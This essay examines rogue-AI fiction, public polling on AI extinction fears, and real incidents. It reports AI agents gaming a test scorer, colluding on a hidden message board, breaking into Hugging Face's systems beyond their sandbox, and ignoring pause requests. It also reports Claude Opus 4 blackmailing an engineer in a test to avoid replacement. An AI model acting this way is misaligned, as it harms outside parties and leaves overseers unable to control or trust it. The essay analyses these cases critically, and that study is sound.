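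This reading predates the current alarm. In a 2012 essay quoted by The New Atlantis, the French sociologist Bruno Latour wrote that Victor's crime was that "he abandoned the creature to itself", and that people should care for their technologies as they do for their children. The novel partly supports him. The Swissinfo article *Frankenstein* notes that the creature begins with good intentions and turns violent only after Victor rejects him and other people attack him. Elisabeth Bronfen, a literary scholar at the University of Zurich, tells Swissinfo that Shelley seems to sympathise with the creature, who speaks poetically while Victor sounds like a fanatic.

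Latour's advice is hard to apply to AI, because Frankenstein's creature turns violent out of loneliness, and nobody has shown that AI systems go wrong for that reason. Victor also abandons his creature, whereas AI companies test and sell their models and replace them every few months. A company resembles Victor more closely if it can monitor what its system is doing but doesn't.

Budde argues that companies fear falling behind their competitors and governments react too late, so responsibility is spread among many of them and nobody fully accepts it. Shelley left this problem out. Her Victor works alone, so readers can easily decide whom to blame. She does include one official, a magistrate in Geneva, who tells Victor when asked for help that the creature seems to have powers that would defeat anything a magistrate could do.

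Guillermo del Toro, who directed a 2025 film of *Frankenstein*, also criticizes people. WBUR's *What can 'Frankenstein' teach us about AI?* (2025) replays an interview in which he says he worries less about artificial intelligence than about "natural stupidity". He wanted his Victor to share some of the arrogance of the "tech bros", who create things without considering the consequences.

### Horror films, Skynet and HAL

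The American Conservative's *What Masters of Horror Can Teach Us About AI* finds one moral in 1930s horror films: "Don't trust the science." In *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* (1931), a colleague warns Jekyll that there are bounds he should not cross, and Jekyll insists there are none. The archaeologist in *The Mummy* (1932) refuses to rebury what he has found because he thinks he owes it to science to go on. The essay compares these men to the AI industry, which is racing to build something its own creators consider dangerous.

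The comparison is fair as a judgement of character, but these films make the remedy look too easy. Jekyll could have prevented Hyde by listening to his colleague, whereas an AI company that listened to its critics and stopped might be overtaken by a less cautious one. The moral "don't trust the science" also fits AI poorly, because many of the people warning about AI are scientists.

In *Cineplexity* (2026), from the American public radio network NPR, two journalists draw different lessons from the same group of films. Scott Detrow says *The Terminator* clearly showed the danger that AI, if given too much power, will seize control and come to kill people. He connects this with the growing use of AI in drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Geoff Brumfiel prefers *Ex Machina*, because at the end viewers realise they never knew what the robot Ava was thinking. Both are more cautious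 than the headline, which is that Hollywood "saw it coming". Detrow doesn't think AI is anywhere near seizing nuclear silos, and Brumfiel doubts that people are heading for the *Terminator* scenario just yet.

Brumfiel's lesson is easier to defend than Detrow's because it requires only that people don't fully understand how these systems work, which most engineers who build them would admit. The headline gives Hollywood too much credit. Film-makers have imagined so many disasters that some were bound to resemble later events. Brumfiel himself complains that using human bodies as batteries, as the machines do in *The Matrix*, makes no thermodynamic sense.

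Rojas (2026), in *Forget Skynet*, an article for the entertainment site Den of Geek, thinks Skynet makes for easy conversation but may obscure harder questions, and that HAL, whose orders conflict, is the more useful warning. He asks readers to imagine telling a machine to get them to the airport as quickly as possible. A human driver would know, without being told, not to steal a car or drive through a playground. Nobody could list every such exception for a machine, and the gaps matter more as the machine becomes more capable and people give it broader tasks. Norbert Wiener made much the same argument using the story *The Monkey's Paw*.

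Some commentators think the stories have done only harm. *AI and Armageddon*, an essay in the newsletter Un-Woke in Indiana, calls the fear of AI "our latest moral panic" and partly blames novels and films for it. The writer thinks worries about jobs are overblown but not entirely fanciful, and that it is close to paranoia to fear that AI will become sentient, escape and replace humanity. He argues that an AI Armageddon is only speculation, unlike nuclear weapons, which at least exist.

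A danger can be real even if novelists wrote about it first, though films can also make people afraid. The essay itself suggests that frightening films about nuclear war may have helped to prevent one. It also includes *Fail-Safe* (1962) in its list of paranoid stories about sentient computers, where the novel hardly belongs, because a faulty component rather than a sentient computer sends American bombers towards Moscow. The writer ends by wondering whether he should sit down calmly, "take a stress pill" and think again, which is HAL's advice to the astronaut who is about to disconnect him.

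### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. Each AI agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got round both restrictions and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face and part of OpenAI's own research network.

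The trouble began when agents got stuck on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. One agent left a request for help where others could find it, and the agents began using that place as a message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI. They found that about 1,200 agents used the board and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

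The agents were trying to pass the test, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read that the scorer would also check how they got the flag, so they looked for ways to make their cheating appear legitimate. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so days of hacking did not improve the agents' results.

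Press reports tended to make the agents sound either more rebellious or more innocent than they were. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, uses the word "rogue" and describes agents that escaped OpenAI's control. A month earlier, Fortune (2026) said the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. It quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

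The August reports make the claim of ignorance hard to maintain. OpenAI quotes one agent's written reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". Another agent reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. It carried on after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as permission. Some agents refused outright. One called the activity on the board "clearly unethical", and another acted to stop the others from transferring private data.

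Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day, and locked away the model that had caused most of the damage.

Outsiders know less about this than the amount of detail suggests. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, almost all of their data came from a single week, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. They had so much text to read that they delegated much of it to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also had to infer the motives of the agents they were investigating largely from those agents' written reasoning, which is decent evidence but may not include everything that influenced them.

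### Was it a revolt?

The agents had no bodies, so they were more like HAL, Colossus or Skynet than Ava or the robots of *R.U.R.* Their goals differed from those of nearly all fictional rebels. Unlike Radius in *R.U.R.*, they never demanded freedom or complained about their work, and they broke into another company because they were trying so hard to finish their work.

However, OpenAI did not exactly give them this goal either. It wanted to know whether the agents could exploit the software, but they pursued a passing score. During the main model's training, OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded more and more elaborate cheating, which may have taught the model to behave this way. The program that learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin is a much simpler case of the same problem. Some agents went further and stopped working on their own tasks to collect passwords and access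 that might be useful to the group, which one of them called a "swarm". Instrumental convergence predicts this behavior, which doesn't require self-determination, though an onlooker could easily mistake it for a wish for power.

The old stories were most accurate about coordination. Colossus joins forces with another computer, and Domin plans to keep his robots from uniting. OpenAI also tried to keep its agents apart, but they found one another and divided up the work. One agent gave out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. They were less disciplined than the machines in the films, though. Agents got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause, and some refused to take part even though they had received the same kind of task as those that attacked.

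People stopped the agents, and OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data. This was not a full loss of control by the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because regaining control was not extremely difficult. Still, the attack went on for days before OpenAI noticed, which is uncomfortable. One of the investigators, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot that may also be the last.

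The incident gives little support to the popular warning about later generations. The agent that started the board passed its notes to another agent, which had the same task and a larger budget and took over much of the organising. But neither agent built the other, and everyone responsible was still at work when the damage was discovered.

### Malice and consciousness

Critics of the rogue-machine story often say that it teaches people to look for malice. Rojas cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has argued that a catastrophe requires only a very capable machine and people who can't specify perfectly what they want, not evil intentions. People who expect malice may relax when they don't see any. Fortune's assurance that the AI was just completing a task invites that mistake, though the magazine admits it is unsure whether this makes the incident more or less scary.

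The charge that these stories show machines hating people is fair to *The Matrix*, where a program calls human beings a disease, and to Radius in *R.U.R.*, but not to many of the best-known stories, since neither HAL nor Colossus hates anybody. Some viewers do notice this. Brumfiel concludes from HAL and Ava that machines can have consequences their creators never intended, which is close to Russell's point.

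The absence of malice is also less reassuring than it sounds. If a contractor broke into a building to finish a job, knowing he had no permission to enter, few people would be satisfied to hear that he bore the owner no grudge. Some of the agents at Hugging Face were in roughly that position, though it is unclear what "knowing" means for a machine.

The second complaint is that the stories make consciousness seem necessary for AI to be dangerous. *Terminator 2* even gives the time Skynet becomes self-aware, 2:14 in the morning. A viewer might conclude that nobody need worry until a similar moment arrives. This can mislead sceptics as much as believers. *AI and Armageddon* treats becoming sentient and escaping control as a single fear, so a reader who thinks computers will never be sentient may assume that they will never escape control either.

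The complaint seems largely right, though it applies more to the stories people remember than to what writers have written. A defender of the stories can answer that drama needs characters, that viewers know this, and that *Fail-Safe* reached a wide audience without any conscious machine. This defence is only partly convincing, because journalists keep returning to the films with machine characters, as Detrow does with *The Terminator* on the radio.

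### Who gets the blame

A headline that says an AI went rogue blames the machine and can make the company that built it look like a victim. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) instead reports that OpenAI missed several signs of trouble and failed to act on others. OpenAI says one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet, as early as late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know what those observations meant.

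OpenAI had also made several choices that increased the risk. It ran the tests with weaker safeguards than its customers get, and later found that the usual ChatGPT set-up could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It had a system for monitoring the agents' reasoning but didn't run it on these tests, a failure of oversight like the one in the *Frankenstein* columns. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

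In many of the stories, including *R.U.R.* and *Ex Machina*, people are to blame, and most of the commentators who used *Frankenstein* in 2026 did so to make that point. The word "rogue" therefore hides human responsibility more than the plots do.

Even a story in which the maker is at fault may mislead readers about what went wrong. Victor and Nathan are arrogant men working in private, and readers may look for somebody like them. OpenAI's account instead describes teams that didn't pass on what they knew, a test full of tasks nobody had solved, and monitoring that covered other work. OpenAI calls the incident a warning shot "for us and for the world". The rest of the industry can learn from it, but the phrase also makes the responsibility sound shared, when it belonged mostly to OpenAI.

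### Tomorrow's doomsday and today's harm

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial headed *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It made the common complaint that talk of killer machines draws attention away from biased software, surveillance and false information. Such talk may also suit companies, because a product that could destroy the world sounds impressive, and regulators focused on the risk of extinction have less time for programs that wrongly refuse people loans.

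The complaint that fear of rogue AI distracts from present harms is plausible where time is limited, as in a parliamentary committee. For the public and the press, the evidence points the other way. In the New York Times, concern about jobs and ethics grew in the same years as the fear of losing control, so one didn't crowd out the others. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found in survey experiments that reading about existential risk did not make people less worried about present harms.

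Since July 2026 it has also been harder to treat loss of control as purely a future problem, because Hugging Face had to deal with a break-in that no human had ordered. The same failures of monitoring and reporting could also let ordinary harms go unnoticed, so some remedies would help with both. But better isolation for test agents, for example, would not help someone whose loan application was refused by a biased program.

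### Can the stories teach the machines?

Language models learn from text that includes stories about machines that turn on their makers. If a model learns from those stories how an AI is supposed to behave, the stories could help cause the behavior people fear.

The idea became prominent because of a test Anthropic ran in 2025. Claude Opus 4, working for a fictional company, learned that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In most versions of the test, it threatened to reveal the affair. Fortune (2025) calls the test "highly contrived", since its designers had left the model no real options except to accept being replaced or attempt blackmail. Anthropic reported that the model generally preferred ethical means of preserving itself when it had any. Models from other companies later behaved similarly.

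In May 2026, Anthropic said it believed the original source of Claude's blackmail attempts was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Euronews, 2026). Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers as writing that the model "most likely learned" such behaviour through science fiction stories. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*, earlier models resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of trials, while no model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has done so in testing. Anthropic found that training on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, and on stories in which AIs behave admirably, improved the models' behaviour.

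This is good news if it holds outside the tests, but it is weak evidence about the cause, because better stories might improve a model's behaviour whatever caused the fault. Newspapers around the world have also described the blackmail test, so newer models may behave better partly because they recognise it. Anthropic chose the training text, so it has an obvious interest in an explanation that puts some of the blame on novelists, though its researchers are suitably cautious in saying "most likely".

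The Next Web (2026) finds the explanation for Claude's blackmail almost disappointingly simple. The test resembled the opening of a familiar kind of story, and Claude continued it in the familiar way. If that is right, the blackmail was not evidence that Claude had goals of its own. But an engineer who received the threat would have the same problem either way, and a model with access to real email could do real harm even if it was only continuing a story.

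Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the general idea by training several language models from scratch and varying how much of the training text was about AI behaving badly or well. More text about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against what people intend, made the models behave noticeably worse. More text about well-behaved AI lowered their misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent. The further training that companies usually give models to make them helpful and safe weakened these effects but did not remove them.

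The experiment is much better evidence of cause than Anthropic's statement, because the researchers controlled the models' training text. But the models had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), probably far fewer than the largest commercial models. The added documents were also synthetic texts written for the experiment, so it can't separate the influence of *The Terminator* from that of newspaper columns or research papers. Researchers who publish warnings about AI may be contributing to the problem as much as screenwriters are.

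*Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Anthropic researchers, had reported a similar result in 2025. Reward hacking means getting a good score by cheating. A model trained on documents that discussed whether Claude cheats, but gave no examples to copy, cheated more or less often depending on what the documents claimed. Standard further training removed the most severe behaviour. In both experiments, what a model read about AI affected how it behaved, and developers could counteract at least some of the effect. Developers can also add better stories to the training data, which seems more practical than asking novelists to stop writing about rebellious robots.

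The attack on Hugging Face can be explained without this. Programmers use the words "swarm" and "collective" too, even though they sound like science fiction. OpenAI attributes the behaviour to training that rewarded cheating, to agents that hardly ever gave up, and to goals they picked up from one another. The behaviour also resembles that of a much older program that was supposed to win a boat race but instead kept circling to collect the same targets, because these earned points. That program had learned by playing the game, not by reading, so it can't have got the idea from a story.

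## How common is the fear, and do fiction or faith increase it?

In the autumn of 2026, between a third and nearly three-quarters of Americans thought AI might wipe out humanity, depending on how pollsters asked.

The lowest figure is 33 per cent, the share of people who saw a high risk of human extinction from AI in a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos, reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). The poll asked people to rate the risk of each item on a list of possible consequences of AI. It ran from 9 to 13 October and covered 2,545 adults, although some questions went to only half of them. The highest figure is 73 per cent, the share who were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026),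 released on 30 September.

Politico's result lies in between. Its pollsters questioned 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). Seventeen per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk of this and 26 per cent a moderate one, so 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk.

These results are more consistent than they seem. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2 per cent can reasonably be concerned about it without calling the risk high. If only Politico's two strongest answers count, its total falls to 37 per cent, close to ABC's figure. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a slightly lower number from a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted for the magazine The Argument between 29 May and 3 June.

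| What people said about AI | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that it could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| At least a moderate risk that it will destroy humanity | 63% | Politico, in Blaze Media |
| Very concerned that it could threaten human survival | 38% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| A significant risk or near certainty that it will destroy humanity | 37% | Politico, in Blaze Media |
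| A high risk of human extinction | 33% | ABC News |
| Extinction is likely | 27% | The Argument, in Jain |

Roughly a third of Americans seem to believe the strong version, and about another third think extinction is possible enough to worry about. The polls also differ in their dates and samples, so wording probably doesn't explain every gap between their results.

Newspapers and websites mostly reported the higher figures. The headline of *Politico* (2026), in the Russian daily Kommersant, said that 63 per cent of Americans believe an AI apocalypse is likely enough to take seriously. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* presented the same figure as a measure of fear. But many of those 63 per cent had called the risk only moderate, and a person can see a moderate risk without feeling afraid. In a spring survey of 1,099 American citizens, YouGov (2026)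 let people choose as many words as they liked to describe their feelings about advances in AI. More than half chose "cautious" and 47 per cent "concerned", but only 23 per cent chose "scared".

### Fear before and after the summer of 2026

The polling firm YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth". In a 2023 survey of 20,810 adults, 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. By late 2024 the share had fallen to 36 per cent, according to MarketingProfs, though it was 49 per cent among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. YouGov reported that the share rose again during 2025.

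The fear was higher a few months after the launch of ChatGPT than at the end of 2024, when the models were much better, so it doesn't simply grow as AI becomes more capable. News coverage might explain the early peak, since prominent researchers and businesspeople were publicly calling for a pause in AI development in the spring of 2023.

YouGov has also asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and 41 per cent were concerned. Since AI is a technology, this figure should be at least as high as the one for AI. It is no higher than some of the AI figures, which suggests that many people give a general answer about frightening machines and haven't formed a separate estimate for AI.

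In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and in September several people at AI companies warned about their own products. Politico's pollsters began work the day after Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69 per cent of 1,277 adults had followed the news that AI companies wanted to slow down, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

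However, these events don't seem to have changed general opinion much. In the same poll, 39 per cent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August, a difference small enough to be chance. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same as in March. In early June, before the attack, a quarter of voters already thought extinction likely. Opinion about extinction may have moved more than opinion about AI in general, but only polls that asked the same extinction question before and after July could show that.

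### Do people fear the machine or its owner?

Extinction is different from loss of control, because a government could kill everyone with perfectly obedient AI. Polls about extinction usually leave out how it would happen, so they don't separate the two.

The most direct question about control comes from a Russian survey. From 3 to 6 November 2026, the polling firm Russian Field and the science site Naked Science asked 1,800 adults online whether fears that AI could get out of human control were justified or exaggerated. The newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda reports that 18 per cent called them "definitely justified", 41 per cent called them "rather justified", and 31 per cent thought them exaggerated. The question is fairly balanced because it offers both views on equal terms, but "rather justified" is a weak endorsement of the fear.

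Among Russians over 60, 68 per cent called the fear justified, compared with 49 per cent of those under 30. In the United States, the young seem gloomier about AI in general. ABC's pollsters found that 65 per cent of adults under 30 thought AI was bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 40 and over. The two questions are too different to compare properly, but the American result makes it hard to dismiss the worry as old people's suspicion of new machines.

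In the ABC poll, 62 per cent of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI. That is nearly twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction. This passive loss of control is very close to what happens in Forster's *The Machine Stops*. It is also easier to imagine from experience than extinction, since most people have found that they can no longer get around a city without a phone.

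When pollsters ask people to choose their greater worry about AI, machines acting on their own usually come second. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent were more concerned that humans would use AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about autonomous agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a September poll, in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but even more worried about what people would do with them. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, found that voters who had to choose leaned towards economic disruption, rather than AI falling out of human control, as the greater worry.

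A forced choice can make a common fear look rare, though. A voter may be very worried about both human misuse and autonomous agents and still pick misuse, which she has already seen. The 33 per cent are those who worry *more* about autonomous agents, so the share who worry about them at all must be larger.

The wording of a poll question can also make a fear look more common than it is. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 80 per cent of respondents to an Associated Press-NORC poll in late September thought it extremely or very important for the United States to ensure that AI stays under human control. This does not measure fear, because most people would presumably also say it is very important that bridges stay up, without expecting them to fall.

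### What pollsters leave out

None of these polls includes a question about humanoid robots, or about whether later generations will be able to control AI. YouGov does ask whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence, in one of the long-running surveys described in Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* But "robot" could mean an android or a mechanical arm, and a robot could be more intelligent than people and still be under their control. The Japanese questionnaire that Ferrari and colleagues borrowed does include a question about whether androids will soon control humans, but it was used in a laboratory rather than a national poll.

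The polls also reveal little about when people expect a disaster. Someone who expects one next year and someone who fears for her great-grandchildren would both tell Politico's pollsters that the risk was significant. The popular warning places the disaster in the lifetimes of later generations, and the headline figures can't show how many people agree with that timing.

California Insider asked its readers about two of the claims in the popular fear, self-determination and succession. Seventy-six per cent agreed that advanced AI systems would develop objectives that humans had not specified, and 73 per cent that such systems would produce other AI systems beyond direct human control. Both figures are high, but they come from readers who chose to answer a survey on the subject, so they don't show what the public believes. The similar figures suggest that the two claims appeal to much the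 same audience.

It is also unclear how deeply people hold these beliefs. In the poll for The Argument, only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Only about 2 per cent both thought extinction likely and ranked AI that high, while a quarter thought extinction likely but didn't. Jain's headline says they "don't care". That may be unfair, since a voter who can't pay the rent will probably name prices first whatever she expects of AI, and she might also doubt that voting would make any difference.

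### Do stories make people afraid?

Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee's *Fear of Autonomous Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gave one of the first good estimates of how common the fear is. In a national survey of 1,541 American adults, which asked about fear of robots that make their own decisions and robots that take people's jobs, about 26 per cent reported a heightened level of fear. People who had seen or read more science fiction tended to be more afraid.

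Science fiction may have frightened its viewers, or people who already worry about robots may choose to watch films about them. Some other trait may also lead people both to watch the films and to worry. Liang and Lee's results suggest such a trait, because people who feared robots also tended to fear unemployment, drones and loneliness, and films about robots are very unlikely to have caused the fear of loneliness.

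A survey could find more fear of robots among science fiction fans even if films had frightened nobody. Suppose that 250 people in an imaginary town of 1,000 are afraid of robots, and that films have had no effect on any of them. Suppose also that worriers are drawn to frightening subjects, so 60 per cent of the fearful people are science fiction fans, compared with 40 per cent of the rest. The town then has 450 fans, of whom 150 are afraid, and 550 other people, of whom 100 are afraid. A pollster would find fear in 33 per cent of the fans and only 18 per cent of the others.

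*The Hollywood Robot Syndrome* (2016), a survey of 379 older adults (average age 66) by S. Shyam Sundar, Franklin Waddell and Eun Hwa Jung, found nearly the opposite of what Liang and Lee found. The more robots people could recall from films and other media, the less anxious they were about robots. Those who remembered humanlike or sympathetic robots had more positive attitudes. This too is only a correlation, and people who like robots may remember more of them.

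Both results could be right, because "science fiction" includes C-3PO, the harmless robot in *Star Wars*, as well as the Terminator. People who grew up with one may have learned something quite different from people who grew up with the other. Measuring only how much science fiction people consume doesn't separate these influences, so the result may depend on which films were popular among the people sampled.

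In *"Scary Robots"* (2019), Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal presented a representative sample of 1,078 people in Britain with eight common narratives about AI, matching the four hopes and four fears in Cave and Dihal's scheme. Narratives about automation were the best known, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than humans. Only the hopes that AI would make life easier and longer aroused more excitement than concern, while the other two hopes worried people more than they excited them.

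People in the survey were uneasy even about some stories meant to be attractive. A promise that AI will satisfy every desire, or bring military dominance, may sound threatening to someone who expects this to come at their expense. But the survey doesn't show that the stories caused the unease. A warehouse worker who is worried by a story about automation may already have been worried because of their job.

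When Cave and colleagues asked British respondents what AI was, 42 per cent gave a plausible definition, but 25 per cent thought it meant robots. If many people still think this, some of those who tell pollsters they fear AI may be picturing robots, which makes the polls harder to interpret. Respondents also felt they had no influence over how AI develops, and blamed the power of companies or governments, or thought that nobody could stop technology. This may help explain why so few of the American voters who expected extinction made AI one of their main issues.

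### What happens when researchers control the story

Experiments can separate the effect of a story from the traits of the people who choose it. In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter ran one that asked Americans about fully autonomous weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots". Participants who had seen more films about frightening armed machines opposed such weapons more strongly. This finding, like Liang and Lee's, is a correlation rather than an experimental result.

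In the experimental part of their study, Young and Carpenter reminded some participants of science fiction before asking their opinion of the weapons. The reminder did not turn the public as a whole against killer robots. It mainly affected people who already consumed a lot of science fiction, strengthening the link between the films and opposition to the weapons.

Even this result shows only that a reminder can bring old films to mind when people form an opinion, not that the films originally created the opinion. People can also oppose autonomous weapons without believing the weapons will rebel, because they worry about civilians or because nobody would be accountable for the deaths.

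The museum visitors who found Telenoid less eerie after reading a friendly story about it provide clearer evidence that fiction can change reactions to a particular robot, at least briefly. However, that story reduced unease rather than increasing it, and its readers were about to meet the robot, unlike viewers of *The Terminator*.

More recent experiments have used news instead of fiction. Across three experiments with 10,800 people, Hoes and Gilardi showed participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe, but most participants remained much more concerned about immediate harms. If a few headlines can raise this concern, a vivid film could plausibly do the same, though people may discount the film because they know it is invented.

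None of these experiments can include a comparison group unfamiliar with stories about rogue machines, because almost every adult already knows the plot of a film about them. The experiments therefore measure only the effect of one more story or reminder. If decades of such stories had made the whole public somewhat more fearful, one more might add almost nothing, and the results would wrongly suggest that fiction has no influence.

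On present evidence, fiction probably influences what people imagine when they worry about AI more than whether they worry. The rise and fall in YouGov's figures between 2023 and 2025 weakly supports this, because concern moved by ten points while the well-known films stayed the same.

### Are believers more afraid?

Sermons about the image of the beast show what some congregations hear, but not whether believers fear AI more than other people do.

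American polls by party offer a rough test of whether faith increases the fear, because white evangelicals vote heavily for Republicans. If their faith made them much more afraid of extinction by AI, one might expect Republicans to be more afraid than Democrats. In the ABC poll, 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 40 per cent of Democrats. In Politico's poll, 17 per cent of each party were almost certain that AI would destroy humanity.

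This is weak evidence against the idea that strong religious belief leads directly to fear of extinction. President Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax, and Republicans may be following him rather than their pastors. Many Democrats are also devout, including most Black Protestants.

The belief that people bear the image of God gives Christians a reason to dislike machines that imitate people, but the belief that God will decide how the world ends gives them a reason not to expect AI to end it. The Southern Baptists' 2019 statement includes both beliefs. A questionnaire that combined disapproval of AI and fear of extinction into a single score could miss both tendencies.

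Dislike of "playing God" is another possible link. *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science* (2019), by the psychologists Adam Waytz and Liane Young, reports seven studies in which people condemned scientific procedures that they thought involved playing God. People with a stronger aversion were also less willing to fund science. This aversion could make people hostile to artificial persons without making them expect those persons to escape human control. Someone who objects to human cloning on these grounds doesn't usually expect the clones to take over. Nonbelievers can feel the aversion too, if they think that some powers are too great for anyone to use.

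Thinking about God may even make people more open to AI. In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright (2023) reported eight experiments with 2,462 participants. People prompted to think about God were more willing to consider AI recommendations on matters ranging from food to investments and dental treatment. Karataş and Cutright propose that thinking about God made people feel small and reminded them that humans make mistakes, which weakened their preference for human advice.

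These results call for some caution, because other psychologists have had trouble repeating several well-known experiments that remind people of God. The results also concern small decisions. A person who lets a program choose her investment fund can take her money out, and she may feel differently about a system that nobody can switch off. But if Karataş and Cutright are right, humility before God could weaken people's confidence that they should decide for themselves, which is one of the defences against passive loss of control.

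### Distrusting AI and asking it for advice

Some religious people who are wary of AI also consult it about moral and spiritual questions. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 73 per cent of Americans said AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God. That year, the Christian research firm Barna found that about three in ten American adults considered spiritual advice from AI as trustworthy as a pastor's. The share was, if anything, slightly higher among practising Christians.

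The simplest explanation is that these are mostly different people. The two figures, 73% and 30%, add up to 103%, so even if Pew and Barna had surveyed the same sample, only 3% would have to belong to both groups. A church can contain a majority who think a chatbot should not discuss God and a minority who ask it about their prayers.

But one person can also hold both attitudes. In the ABC poll, 57 per cent of Americans thought AI was bad for society and 50 per cent thought it was good for them personally, so at least 7 per cent thought both. People often use things they would like society to have less of, such as cars and social media. A believer who thinks AI will damage the next generation may still ask it how to forgive her brother, because she can get an answer free, at once and without anyone at church knowing.

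People may also want information from AI without accepting its authority. In *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023), Joshua Conrad Jackson, Kai Chi Yam and colleagues compared visitors to a Buddhist temple that had begun to use a robot preacher. In a Taoist temple, they randomly assigned visitors to hear a sermon from a robot or a person. Listeners found the robots less credible, and their religious commitment was lower afterwards. A follow-up study suggested that this was partly because a preacher needs a mind to be credible. Listeners want to know that a preacher believes what he says and has made sacrifices for it, but people can look up a verse without needing that assurance.

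This distinction may not last in private use. A robot in a temple is obviously a substitute for a priest, so worshippers notice what it lacks. A chatbot begins as a way to look things up, and no clear moment marks when its user starts to treat its answers as guidance. A believer watching for a machine that demands worship could miss this change, because the chatbot has only answered her questions.
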